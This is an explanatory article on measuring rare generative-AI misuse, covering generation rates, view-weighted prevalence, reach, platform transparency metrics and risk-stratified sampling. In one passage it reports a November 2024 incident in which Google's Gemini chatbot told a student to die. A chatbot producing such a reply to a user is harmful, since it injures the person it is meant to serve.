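# Measuring rare AI misuse by outputs, views and reach

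## What outputs, views and reach each count

People use generative AI to write scam messages, make fake intimate pictures of classmates, forge documents and fill social media with propaganda. Most of what these systems produce is harmless, so measuring misuse means estimating a small fraction of a very large total. AI companies, social media platforms and outside researchers publish such estimates, which differ partly because they count different things. The generation rate is the share of an AI system's outputs in a stated period that are harmful under a stated definition. Exposure prevalence is the share of all views in a stated period that went to content breaking a stated rule. Reach is the number or share of distinct people who saw the content at least once. Companies also publish enforcement counts of the items they remove, the accounts they ban and the reports they file. These counts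 rise when misuse grows, but also when companies put more effort into detecting it.

Misuse here means a person using an AI system to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), defines it as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm. The paper distinguishes this from misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and from mistakes, in which the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would do so. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) discusses an incident in November 2024 in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. This was a system failure rather than misuse, since the harm came from the chatbot's reply and not from a user's plan.

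The DeepMind definition also requires that the harm go against the developer's wishes. That condition is better dropped when counting, because it would exclude "nudify" apps, whose makers sell the ability to undress people in photographs. The vast majority of these apps explicitly target women, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An output also seldom reveals intent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who posed as lawyers and used ChatGPT mostly to translate their messages to and from victims. Seen alone, such a translation can pass for ordinary legal correspondence. So in practice, people count content that breaks a written rule and infer misuse from it.

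### From prompt to effect

A harmful item passes through up to six steps: someone writes a prompt, the system returns an output, someone posts it, the post gets views, the views come from some number of people, and some of those people (or the person depicted) suffer an effect. OpenAI's report describes a case that shows most of these steps. A user linked to Rybar, a network of Telegram and X accounts that likely originates in Russia, gave ChatGPT a single prompt and got back seven tweets. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. By X's own statistics, the most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI therefore concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the AI origin of the text.

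No single party holds the record of all six steps. Prompts and outputs are in the logs of whoever runs the model, which may not be the company that built it. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, distinguish the developer, the host whose servers run the model, and the maker of the application that people use. OpenAI fills all three roles for ChatGPT, whereas Mistral built Mistral Large and Microsoft hosts it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, in which case there may be no company log.

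A generation rate can miss harm that continues after a model refuses to help. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. Weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. A rate computed from OpenAI's logs would count the refusal as a harmless output and leave out the posts that followed.

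Once a user copies an output elsewhere, the AI company can mostly no longer track it. OpenAI found the six tweets by searching for exact matches to the generated text, which works only for posts that investigators can find and read. The platform has the post and its view log, but often cannot tell whether an AI system made the content, let alone which one. Outsiders have little beyond the public view counters. *Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content*, from CSMR, a University of Michigan centre on social media, points out that external measurers who want to know what people find when they search cannot access the platform's search logs.

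The effect is the hardest step to observe. Victims know what happened to them, but embarrassment or fear of further harm keeps many from reporting it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. AI companies have to guess the effect from what the perpetrators do. For a romance scam that very likely ran from Cambodia, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers typed. This suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. News reports and public incident databases supply some of the missing information, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats them as a way to find incidents that a provider's own monitoring may miss.

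In *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 86 papers and reports on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, all through one-off lab studies. Even with better logs, researchers measuring real-world effects would need a reliable way to detect AI content, a baseline from before the technology arrived and a way to rule out other causes, and all three are available for only a few harms.

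### The formulas

The generation rate is simple division:

generation rate = harmful outputs ÷ all outputs

An output might be one image, one reply or a whole conversation, and the choice changes both the number of harmful outputs and the total. A failure rate on a safety test does not measure how often harmful outputs occur in practice, because the testers chose the prompts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) treats this rate as a conditional probability, to be multiplied by how common that kind of request is in real use. If a model complies with 5% of harmful requests, and one request in 10,000 is harmful, then harmful replies make up 0.0005% of its outputs.

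For exposure prevalence, give each item *j* its number of views, v<sub>j</sub>, and a label, y<sub>j</sub>, which is 1 if the item breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. Then:

exposure prevalence = Σ (v<sub>j</sub> × y<sub>j</sub>) ÷ Σ v<sub>j</sub>

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest computes this formula each day. An item that nobody viewed adds nothing to either sum. Facebook adopted a view-based measure, arguing that content causes harm "by being seen".

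In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, an account of the method at YouTube, Liu writes the share of items and the share of views as weighted averages of the same 0/1 labels. The average is the harmful share of uploads if every video has equal weight, and exposure prevalence if each video is weighted by its share of views. People have used the word "prevalence" for both, as *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) does before preferring the version based on views.

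A short step connects the two. Harmful views equal the number of harmful items times their average views, and all views equal the number of all items times their average views. Dividing one by the other gives, over the same set of items:

exposure prevalence = harmful share of items × (average views per harmful item ÷ average views per item)

Harmful items' share of views equals their share of outputs only if they draw an average audience. If a platform catches violations within minutes, their share of views falls below their share of outputs. A few harmful posts that go viral can raise it far above.

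Reach counts each person once, however often they looked. Write v<sub>ij</sub> for the number of times person *i* viewed item *j*:

reach = the number of people *i* for whom Σ<sub>j</sub> (v<sub>ij</sub> × y<sub>j</sub>) is at least 1

Dividing this count by the number of people who used the platform in the period gives a share. The companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, a quarterly list of the content that the most people see on Facebook in the United States, gives the standard example, in which someone who views the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but one viewer. The guide also shows how much these numbers depend on convention. A view on Facebook's Feed requires the content to cover at least half the screen for at least a quarter of a second, and a "viewer" is an account, so one person with two accounts can count twice.

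### One batch of images, four percentages

Suppose an image generator makes 10 million images in a week, and 1,000 of them are harmful. Users post 1 million of the images to a platform, including 200 of the harmful ones. Of those 200, 190 get 10 views each and the other 10 get 50,000 each, which makes 501,900 harmful views. Generated images together get 100 million views that week, and the platform as a whole serves 10 billion. (All of these numbers are invented.)

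| Denominator | Harmful | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 1,000 | 10 million | 0.01% |
| Generated images posted | 200 | 1 million | 0.02% |
| Views of generated images | 501,900 | 100 million | 0.50% |
| All views on the platform | 501,900 | 10 billion | 0.005% |

The share doubles between the first two rows because users posted one in five of the harmful images but only one in ten of all images. It rises to 0.50% because harmful posted images averaged about 2,510 views, roughly 25 times the average of 100 for all posted images, and the formula above multiplies that ratio by 0.02%. The last two rows have the same numerator and differ a hundredfold only because generated images drew 1% of the platform's views.

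Suppose the platform stops the ten most viewed images before anyone sees them. Harmful views fall by 99.6%. If the generator had refused to make those ten images, its count of harmful outputs would have fallen by 1%. Blocking the 800 harmful images that nobody posted would have cut the generator's harmful outputs by 80% without reducing harmful views on the platform. It could still have prevented harm, since some images injure the person depicted even without an audience. If the platform had removed only the 190 obscure posts, it could have reported 190 removals while preventing at most 0.4% of the harmful views.

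Calculating reach also requires knowing how the harmful views were spread across users. Suppose the platform has 50 million users. If every harmful view came from a different person, the images reached 501,900 people, about 1% of users. If each person reached saw ten of them, the figure is 50,190, or 0.1%. Both are compatible with an exposure prevalence of 0.005%, so we can't tell from the view totals which is correct.

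So a percentage without its denominator is close to meaningless here, and a low one can be true but misleading. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template that makes the choice explicit by specifying who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what period. For the third row of the table, this gives "among views of generated images on this platform, how many went to images that break the rule, per week?"

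Reports should give totals alongside shares. If the generator doubles its output to 20 million images, 2,000 of them harmful, its generation rate stays at 0.01% while the number of harmful images doubles. Tech Policy Press' *Making Social Media Safer Requires Meaningful Transparency* notes that a very small prevalence on Instagram can still mean hundreds of millions of exposures. Integrity Institute's *Meaningful Platform Transparency* says that prevalence is the most useful metric inside a company, where staff use it to set goals and compare product changes, but that the public wants to know the number of exposures and the number of people exposed. Totals can also be hard to interpret because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a rising count of reported incidents can reflect more reporting, more use of AI or more harm per use, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

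### Samples, intervals and labelling errors

The example assumed that somebody knew which images were harmful. In practice, nobody checks all 10 million images, so measurers check a random sample and use its harmful share to estimate the share in the whole. If they sample 100,000 of the generated images and find ten harmful ones, their estimate is 0.01%, which happens to be the true share. Another sample of the same size could easily have contained six harmful images, or fifteen.

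A confidence interval gives a range for the true share that accounts for chance in which images were sampled. For ten harmful images in a sample of 100,000, a standard method gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.005% to 0.018%. The "95%" means that if many people each drew a sample and computed an interval this way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true share. It does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

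A person or an AI model must also decide whether each sampled item breaks the rule, and either can err in two directions. Recall is the share of harmful items that the labeller correctly marks as harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly marks as harmful. Suppose a labeller checks all 1 million posted images, 200 of which are harmful. If it marks 180 of the harmful images, its recall is 90%. If it also marks 1,000 of the 999,800 harmless ones, its false positive rate is only about 0.1%. But it has marked 1,180 images in total, so the measured share is 0.118%, nearly six times the true 0.02%. The usual confidence interval accounts for chance in the sampling but assumes that every label is correct, so a larger sample only narrows the range around the wrong number.

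## How platforms measure the share of views

Meta, YouTube, Snap and Pinterest all estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks their rules. Meta and Pinterest call this prevalence, while YouTube and Snap call it the Violative View Rate, or VVR. The methods they describe follow much the same steps. But the companies count different views and group their rules differently, so a lower number on one platform doesn't mean that its users see harmful content less often.

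### From the view log to a published range

A platform starts from its log of what appeared on people's screens. At the scale Dobi and colleagues describe, one day can bring billions of views of tens of millions of items, so the platform works from a sample.

Facebook samples views rather than posts, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one view. A post that moderators have removed can still enter the sample through views it got before removal.

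Labellers then decide whether each sampled item breaks a rule. At Meta, at least two people review every item and a third settles any disagreement, according to its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022). Hate speech depends on language and local context, so Meta sends hate speech samples to reviewers in different regions, as *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) explains. YouTube's reviewers can consult language experts. The company waits 14 days after a quarter ends before using the reviewers' decisions, which leaves time to correct mistakes, according to Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, an assessment that Google paid for. Pinterest has an AI model do the labelling. In March 2026, Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI tools would help it measure prevalence too.

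If every view has the same chance of selection, the estimate is the share of sampled views that went to violating content. If the platform samples suspicious content more heavily, reviewers find more violations, but the platform then has to correct the estimate for the oversampling. YouTube sorts views into five strata, four for bands of risk scores and one for videos without a score.

A simpler invented case with two strata shows the correction. Suppose 99% of views are low-risk and 1% are high-risk, and reviewers check 5,000 of each. They find 5 violations among the low-risk views (0.1%) and 250 among the high-risk ones (5%). Violations make up 2.55% of the sample, but weighting each rate by its stratum's share of all views gives:

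0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%

YouTube repeats this kind of calculation every day on thousands of views. Its quarterly rate is the average of its daily rates, with more weight on days when people watched more.

The company then publishes a range. YouTube gives a 95% confidence interval and warns that the interval does not account for reviewers' mistakes. Meta also publishes ranges, such as 0.07% to 0.08%, but its 2022 description gives no confidence level for them, so readers can't tell how often such a range should contain the true value.

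### Why the companies weight by views

Facebook compares prevalence to air-quality monitoring, which measures the concentration of a pollutant in the air that people breathe. It lists four ways a harmful post can get views: moderators detect it only after people have seen it, it waits for review, a reviewer wrongly leaves it up, or nobody detects it. Prevalence includes views from all four, whereas a count of removals includes only posts that the company found.

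Meta also publishes a "proactive rate", the share of the content it acts on that it found before any user reported it. For hate speech, this rose from 23.6% to over 97%, according to Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). But a platform could reach 97% while missing most of its hate speech, because the rate leaves out posts that nobody finds. Prevalence falls if Meta shows a harmful post to fewer people without removing it, but the proactive rate stays the same.

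YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* similarly argues against judging a platform by how fast it removes videos. A video that stays up for more than a day but gets only 100 views may do less harm than one that gets thousands of views in a few hours. User reports are not a good substitute either. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports, though this doesn't establish whether prevalence or reports track harm better.

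These arguments support counting views, but they are not reasons to publish only a percentage. When YouTube launched the VVR, it declined to disclose the total number of violating views, the NZ Herald reported. YouTube said a percentage helped put the problem in the context of the whole platform.

### Which views enter the calculation

According to Barnett, the VVR counts a view whenever someone watches a video for any length of time. YouTube's public view counter has its own rules, which have changed. YouTube said that a March 2025 change to how it counts views of Shorts, its short vertical videos, did not affect its transparency figures. In *How New YouTube View Rules Are Impacting Music Marketing*, Houghton reported in September 2026 that YouTube now counts views from the first frame. It is unclear whether this affected the VVR. Including more very brief views could raise or lower such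 a rate, depending on whether people skip violating videos faster than other videos.

Meta's half-screen, quarter-second rule for views comes from the Widely Viewed Content Report, which excludes ads. The company's 2022 description of prevalence gives no such threshold. In that description, Meta says the sample covers parts of Facebook and Instagram that supply more than 90% of views, but doesn't list them, so it is unclear whether comments, private messages, stories and ads count.

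The missing views could change the overall rate. Suppose 0.1% of the views in the measured 90% are of violating content, and the rate in the other 10% is ten times as high. The true overall rate would be 0.19%, almost double the published one.

Some violations are also hard to recognise from the content alone. According to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Initial Estimate Of Bullying On Platform* (2021), Facebook's first bullying figure was 14 to 15 views per 10,000 in the third quarter of 2021. The figure covered only cases that the company could judge without further information, such as a user's report, so it may leave out insults that only the target would understand.

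The VVR covers videos but not comments. It also excludes livestreams, unless they later become ordinary videos. YouTube leaves out spam too, which it mostly removes by closing whole channels. It now puts spam in the same removal category as deceptive practices and scams, but its explanation of the VVR mentions only spam, so it is unclear whether AI-written scams would count.

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, counts views of Snaps (the photos and videos that users send) and Stories (posts that stay up for a limited time). Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) does not specify whether private Snaps are included. For ads, it gives only how many were reported and removed. It also doesn't explain how Snap finds the violating views, so readers can't tell whether the rate includes violations the company never acted on.

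The headline metrics in TikTok's regular enforcement report include no equivalent. An outside dataset, *TikTok — Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, lists these metrics for 2020 to 2026. They include the number of videos removed, the share removed before any user reported them and the share removed before anyone watched them. TikTok (2024) reported removing more than 147 million videos from July to September 2024, the vast majority proactively and before anyone had watched them.

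The share of removed videos that TikTok took down before anyone watched them does not show what share of views went to violating videos. If a platform removes 99 videos that nobody watched and one that got 10 million views, it has removed 99% of them before any views. TikTok also gives some detail on how often people watched videos before it removed them, but even that leaves out violating videos it never found.

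| Company | What it estimates | Views covered | Known exclusions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Prevalence for each of several rules | Parts of Facebook and Instagram with over 90% of views | Some languages and parts of the apps | Half-yearly, with a range for each quarter |
| YouTube | One VVR for all included rules | Video views of any length | Spam, comments, most livestreams | Quarterly, with a 95% interval |
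| Snap | VVR overall and for each rule | Snap and Story views | Not specified | Half-yearly, without intervals |
| Pinterest | Prevalence for each of several rules | Views of items such as Pins | Not specified | Calculated daily, but levels are confidential |
| TikTok | No view share among its headline metrics | None | Not applicable | Quarterly removal figures |

Meta published its integrity reports quarterly until the end of 2025. It then moved to half-yearly reports to match the timetable of the EU's Digital Services Act, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

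Meta publishes a separate figure for each rule, while YouTube publishes one figure for nearly all its rules together, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable. Adding up Meta's figures would not fix this, because a post that breaks two rules could be counted twice.

### How companies report very rare violations

For some categories, a sample contains too few violations to support a narrow range, so Meta publishes only an upper limit. In the last quarter of 2021, terrorist propaganda made up at most 0.05% of views on Facebook and 0.06% on Instagram. The limit for suicide and self-injury content was 0.05% on both apps.

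An upper limit shows only that the true rate is somewhere below it. The rate for terrorist propaganda could have been 0.04% or 0.0004%, and it could have fallen from one to the other without changing the published figure. Upper limits also don't show which harms got more views. In the same quarter, Facebook's estimate for adult nudity was 0.03%, below the limit for terrorist propaganda, but nudity could still have had more views.

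In that quarter, Meta published no prevalence figures for some other categories, including child sexual exploitation, organised hate and spam. It reported that fake accounts made up 5% of Facebook's monthly active users, which is a share of accounts rather than views.

Snap instead publishes rates to five decimal places. For the second half of 2025, terrorism and violent extremism made up 0.00003% of views, or about 3 in 10 million. False information made up 0.00000%, which after rounding could be anything from zero to just under 1 view in 20 million. Without an interval or a sample size, readers can't judge how many of those decimals the data support.

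### What the published figures show

Meta first reported hate speech's share of views on Facebook for the third quarter of 2020, when it put the share at 0.10% to 0.11%. Its figure for the end of 2021 was 0.02% to 0.03%.

When YouTube launched the VVR, it estimated the rate for the last quarter of 2020 at 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. Three years earlier the rate had been 0.63% to 0.72%. YouTube credited much of the fall to its investment in machine learning.

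In the first quarter of 2021 the VVR was 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points, according to a table in Barnett's assessment. His conclusion contradicts the table, putting the VVR at about 0.01%. Figures for newer quarters are in the "Views" section of Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*.

The most recent figures from Meta are for the second quarter of 2026. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes prevalence as stable in most categories since the end of 2025, with these exceptions:

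| Category | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

Meta describes the rise in violent content as 0.05% on each app, meaning 0.05 percentage points. This is a relative increase of about a third on Facebook and about half on Instagram. Meta attributes the increase to real-world events, and the fall in nudity to large language models that closed gaps in its enforcement.

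A change in measurement might also have contributed. In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. If it followed that plan, the figures in the table's two columns come from different methods.

Such changes have affected Meta's figures before. Instagram's rate for nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, which Meta attributed to better reviewer training and procedures. After an earlier apparent rise in the same category, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) stated that actual views of violating content had not increased.

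Rule changes have a similar effect. When YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, the VVR rose slightly because some previously allowed videos now counted as violations. A trend is therefore hard to interpret unless the company discloses changes to its rules and methods, or relabels an old sample under the new ones.

Snap's overall violative view rate (VVR) for the second half of 2025 was about 0.01%, the same as in the first half. But any rate from 0.005% to just under 0.015% rounds to 0.01%, so the actual rate could have nearly tripled without changing the published number. The rates for individual rules add up to 0.014%. Snap also reports a rate of 0.0003% for what it calls severe harms. That is lower than its rate for child sexual exploitation and abuse alone (0.00105%), so the severe group presumably excludes much of that category.

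### What a figure for AI-generated content would require

None of these published rates separates AI-generated content from the rest. Meta and Snap break theirs down by the rule violated, so a fake nude image and a real one can fall into the same category. The guide to Meta's Widely Viewed Content Report says that AI-generated content may appear in the report, but the report includes no separate count of it.

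Meta's published figure on AI misuse is an enforcement count. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it removed over 344,000 ads for nudify apps from Facebook and Instagram. The figure counts ads for the tools, so it doesn't measure how many people saw those ads or the resulting images.

To produce an AI-specific prevalence, a platform would need a second label for the origin of the content. Let a<sub>j</sub> be 1 if AI generated item *j* and 0 if not, with v<sub>j</sub> (views) and y<sub>j</sub> (rule-breaking) as before. The platform could then publish either of two rates:

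violating AI content as a share of all views = Σ (v<sub>j</sub> × y<sub>j</sub> × a<sub>j</sub>) ÷ Σ v<sub>j</sub>

violating share of AI views = Σ (v<sub>j</sub> × y<sub>j</sub> × a<sub>j</sub>) ÷ Σ (v<sub>j</sub> × a<sub>j</sub>)

In the earlier image generator example, violating views of generated images were 0.005% of all views and 0.50% of views of generated images. If generated images grow from 1% to 2% of all views and the same proportion of their views is violating, the first rate doubles to 0.01%, because people see twice as much violating AI content relative to everything else, while the second stays at 0.50%. Comparing the second rate with the violating share of views of other content would show whether AI content is more likely to break the rules.

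The first rate also takes less work to measure, because labellers need to determine the origin of only the sampled items that break a rule. For the second, they also need to know how many of the harmless views went to AI content, although a smaller random subsample could be enough for this if AI content is common.

Pinterest's system could handle either choice. Dobi and colleagues already divide one daily sample by viewers' country, the age of the content and the part of the app where it appeared. If the logs contain a group's total views, the researchers use the sample to estimate only the violating views. Otherwise they estimate both the total and the violating views from the sample. A platform that reliably flagged the origin of every item could count views of AI content from its logs, but most platforms would have to estimate them from a sample.

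Splitting the sample into categories leaves fewer violations to count in each. Barnett's test of YouTube's method used 4,000 sampled views a day and a violation rate of 0.2%. A simple random sample of that size would contain about 730 violating views in a quarter. If a tenth of those were views of AI-generated videos, there would be about 73 to divide among all the rules. YouTube would find more because it samples risky videos more heavily.

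The platform would also have to define "AI-generated" and decide, for example, whether it covers a photograph with an AI-edited background or a human-written script read by a synthetic voice. Even with a clear definition, labellers often won't be able to tell whether content is AI-generated. Suppose they identify 73 of the 730 violating views as AI-generated and 500 as not, and can't decide about the other 157. Violating AI content then makes up between 0.02% and 0.06% of all views, before allowing for sampling error. A larger sample would not narrow that range unless labellers also became better at recognising AI content.

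## Sampling designs for rare harms

The simplest way to estimate a rate is to label a uniform sample, in which every item has the same chance of selection. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples. But when harm is rare, nearly all the labels go to harmless content.

The precision of a uniform sample depends almost entirely on how many positives it contains, meaning items that break the rule. For a sample of n labels and a low harm rate μ:

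relative standard error ≈ 1 ÷ √(nμ)

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, and the relative standard error is that distance divided by the true rate. With 100 positives, the relative standard error is 10%, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side. Liu therefore says that keeping the relative error to at most 20% requires roughly 100 positives. If the harm rate is 0.01%, finding 100 positives takes about a million labels, or eight years of full-time work for one person who labels an item a minute. With 10,000 labels, the platform would expect one positive and have a 37% chance of finding none. Liu reports that uniform samples for YouTube's rarer policies contained no violations more often than not.

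### Sampling in proportion to views

Uniform samples of items are especially poor for estimating exposure prevalence, because a few items get most of the views. In the earlier image generator example, users posted 1 million images, and ten of the harmful ones got 50,000 views each. Suppose researchers draw 10,000 of the images uniformly and weight each by its views. They have a 90% chance of missing all ten viral images, which would leave their estimate close to zero. If they draw one, their estimate is about 5%, ten times the true 0.50%.

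If researchers sample views, as Facebook does, they can expect a sample of 10,000 to include about 50 harmful ones, with a relative standard error of about 14%. Nearly all of those 50 views would be of the same ten images, so mislabeling one image could shift the estimate by a tenth.

The formulas for this kind of sampling usually assume that the same item can be drawn more than once, but many practical algorithms draw each item at most once. This can bias the estimate when a few items have a large share of the views. Liu suggests treating each video as several identical copies that split its weight, so a popular video can still be drawn several times.

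Sampling by views doesn't solve the problem of rarity, however. If 0.01% of views are harmful, 100 positives still take a million labels.

### Stratifying by risk score

Platforms can also use risk scores to decide where to spend their labels. YouTube does this with the strata and weighted average described earlier. If stratum h has a share W<sub>h</sub> of views and a harm rate r<sub>h</sub>, and receives n<sub>h</sub> labels, then:

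variance of the estimate = Σ W<sub>h</sub>² × r<sub>h</sub>(1 − r<sub>h</sub>) ÷ n<sub>h</sub>

For a fixed total number of labels, the variance (the square of the standard error) is smallest when n<sub>h</sub> is proportional to W<sub>h</sub> × √(r<sub>h</sub>(1 − r<sub>h</sub>)). Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. It puts more labels in strata that are large or whose items are hard to predict. Barnett points out that if a stratum had no violations, a single label would be enough to get its rate right.

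In Barnett's test of YouTube's method, the lowest-risk stratum had 80% of views and got 52% of the 4,000 daily labels, while the highest-risk stratum had 1% of views and got 6%. The standard error was 0.054 percentage points on a true rate of 0.2%. A uniform sample of the same size would have given 0.071. When Barnett split each of the four scored strata in two, the error fell only to 0.052.

Liu also recommends using few strata. Each one needs enough positives and negatives for a usable estimate, and fewer videos move between strata when the strata are broad and the platform retrains its classifier.

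### Importance sampling and the square-root rule

Importance sampling takes the same idea further by allowing every item its own selection probability. Let p<sub>j</sub> be item j's share of all views and q<sub>j</sub> the chance that any one draw picks it. After n draws:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ y<sub>i</sub> × p<sub>i</sub> ÷ q<sub>i</sub>

The sum is over the draws, and y is the same 0/1 label as before. If the platform draws an item ten times as often as it would when sampling in proportion to views, each draw of that item counts a tenth as much.

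The estimate's expectation is the sum, over all items, of each item's value times its chance of being drawn. The q<sub>j</sub> cancels, leaving Σ p<sub>j</sub>y<sub>j</sub>, which is the exposure prevalence, so the estimate is unbiased. It stays unbiased however bad the risk score is, provided that every harmful item has some chance of selection and the platform knows that chance.

The choice of q does affect the variance:

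variance = (1/n) × (Σ y<sub>j</sub>p<sub>j</sub>² ÷ q<sub>j</sub> − μ²)

(Liu's article has the number of videos, N, where the formula should have the number of draws, n. This error doesn't affect the result below.) A harmful item with many views and a tiny q<sub>j</sub> can make this variance very large. Owen (2018) warns in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

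The ideal design would draw only harmful items, in proportion to their views. Every draw would then give exactly the right answer. But a platform that could do this would already know all the labels. Liu therefore replaces the unknown label with g(s), the share of views at risk score s that go to violations. The task is now to choose the q<sub>j</sub> that minimise

Σ g(s<sub>j</sub>) × p<sub>j</sub>² ÷ q<sub>j</sub>

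while adding up to 1. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the derivative −g(s<sub>j</sub>)p<sub>j</sub>² ÷ q<sub>j</sub>² must be the same for every item. This gives:

q<sub>j</sub> ÷ p<sub>j</sub> ∝ √g(s<sub>j</sub>)

So if views at one score are 100 times as likely to be violating as views at another, the platform should sample them ten times as heavily. When harm rates are low, this is almost the same as Neyman allocation because 1 − r is close to 1. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes a similar square-root rule as the continuous version of Neyman allocation.

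If the platform samples in proportion to g<sup>a</sup>, the sum in the variance formula becomes (Σ p<sub>j</sub>g<sup>a</sup>) × (Σ p<sub>j</sub>g<sup>1−a</sup>), which is unchanged when a and 1 − a are swapped. Sampling in proportion to the harm rate g itself (a = 1) is therefore exactly as imprecise as ignoring the score (a = 0), and the best value is a = 1/2.

To apply the rule, a platform needs to know g. Liu explains that raw risk scores usually can't be used as g because developers often train classifiers on data with extra violations, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of harm. YouTube can instead estimate g from past labels, either by fitting a smooth curve or by calculating the violation rate for each band of scores.

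### An example with 10,000 labels

Suppose that 1% of views are high-risk and 8% of those are violating, while only 0.02% of the remaining views are. The overall rate is then about 0.1%, and the low-risk views contribute a fifth of it. The platform can afford 10,000 labels. (These numbers are invented.)

| How the platform divides its labels | High-risk labels | Low-risk labels | Expected positives | Relative standard error |
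|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample of views | about 100 | about 9,900 | 10 | 32% |
| Optimal (Neyman) allocation | 1,620 | 8,380 | 131 | 17% |
| Half to each stratum | 5,000 | 5,000 | 401 | 20% |
| In proportion to the harm rate | 8,020 | 1,980 | 642 | 32% |
| Nearly all high-risk | 9,500 | 500 | 760 | 63% |

High-risk views are 400 times as likely to be violating, so by the square-root rule the platform should sample them about 20 times as heavily. That nearly halves the error. A uniform sample would need about 36,000 labels to be as precise.

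The bottom rows show that finding more positives doesn't always make the estimate more precise. Nearly all the extra positives come from the high-risk stratum, whose rate the platform already knows well, and the platform's estimate for the other 99% of views becomes less precise. Liu reports a milder case at YouTube, where importance sampling with stratification more than tripled the positives but narrowed the interval by only a little over 30%. Tripling the positives in a uniform sample would have narrowed it by about 42%.

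Even with the optimal allocation, about 84% of the remaining variance comes from the low-risk stratum, where the platform expects to find fewer than two positives. Each positive there adds 0.012 percentage points to the estimate, about an eighth of the true rate, whereas a high-risk positive adds 0.0006. In nearly one sample in five, the platform would find no low-risk positives. Its estimate would then be around 0.08%, and the usual interval formula would understate the error.

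### Keeping low-score items in the sample

If the platform's past samples contain no low-risk violations, it may estimate the harm rate for low-risk content as zero. The square-root rule would then assign no labels to that content, so the platform could never discover the mistake from later samples, and its overall estimate would stay near 0.08%. Liu warns that this can happen when a platform calculates a separate rate for each band of scores.

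The remedy is a defensive mixture, which Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed. The platform makes a fraction λ of its draws in proportion to views alone and the rest according to the score-based design q:

q<sub>mix</sub> = λp + (1 − λ)q

Because q<sub>mix</sub> is at least λp, no item's weight p ÷ q<sub>mix</sub> can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, no draw counts more than ten times as much as it would in a plain sample of views. Hesterberg also shows that, for several common estimators, the variance in large samples is at most 1/λ times that of plain sampling. He generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with higher values when he trusts the design less.

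In the example, suppose the platform wrongly believes that low-risk views contain no violations. With λ = 0.1, it would still label about 990 of them. The estimate would be unbiased, but its relative standard error would be 45%, which is worse than with uniform sampling. With λ = 0.5, the error would be about 20%. If the score-based design had been right, λ = 0.5 would have raised the error by less than one percentage point over the optimum.

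The mixture also helps when one sample is used to estimate several quantities. Hesterberg gives an example of a design that makes the variance of one estimate 37 times smaller than under simple random sampling, but the variance of another 1,433 times larger. Similarly, a sample that oversamples likely nudity could give poor estimates of hate speech.

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, tested the effect of estimating the best allocation from very few labels. They simulated five strata with error rates between 2% and 35%. One method started with a small pilot sample, then put each new label in the stratum where, judging by the results so far, it would reduce the variance most. Its mean squared error was up to 79 times that of the ideal allocation, while giving every stratum the same number of labels produced at most 1.5 times the ideal's error.

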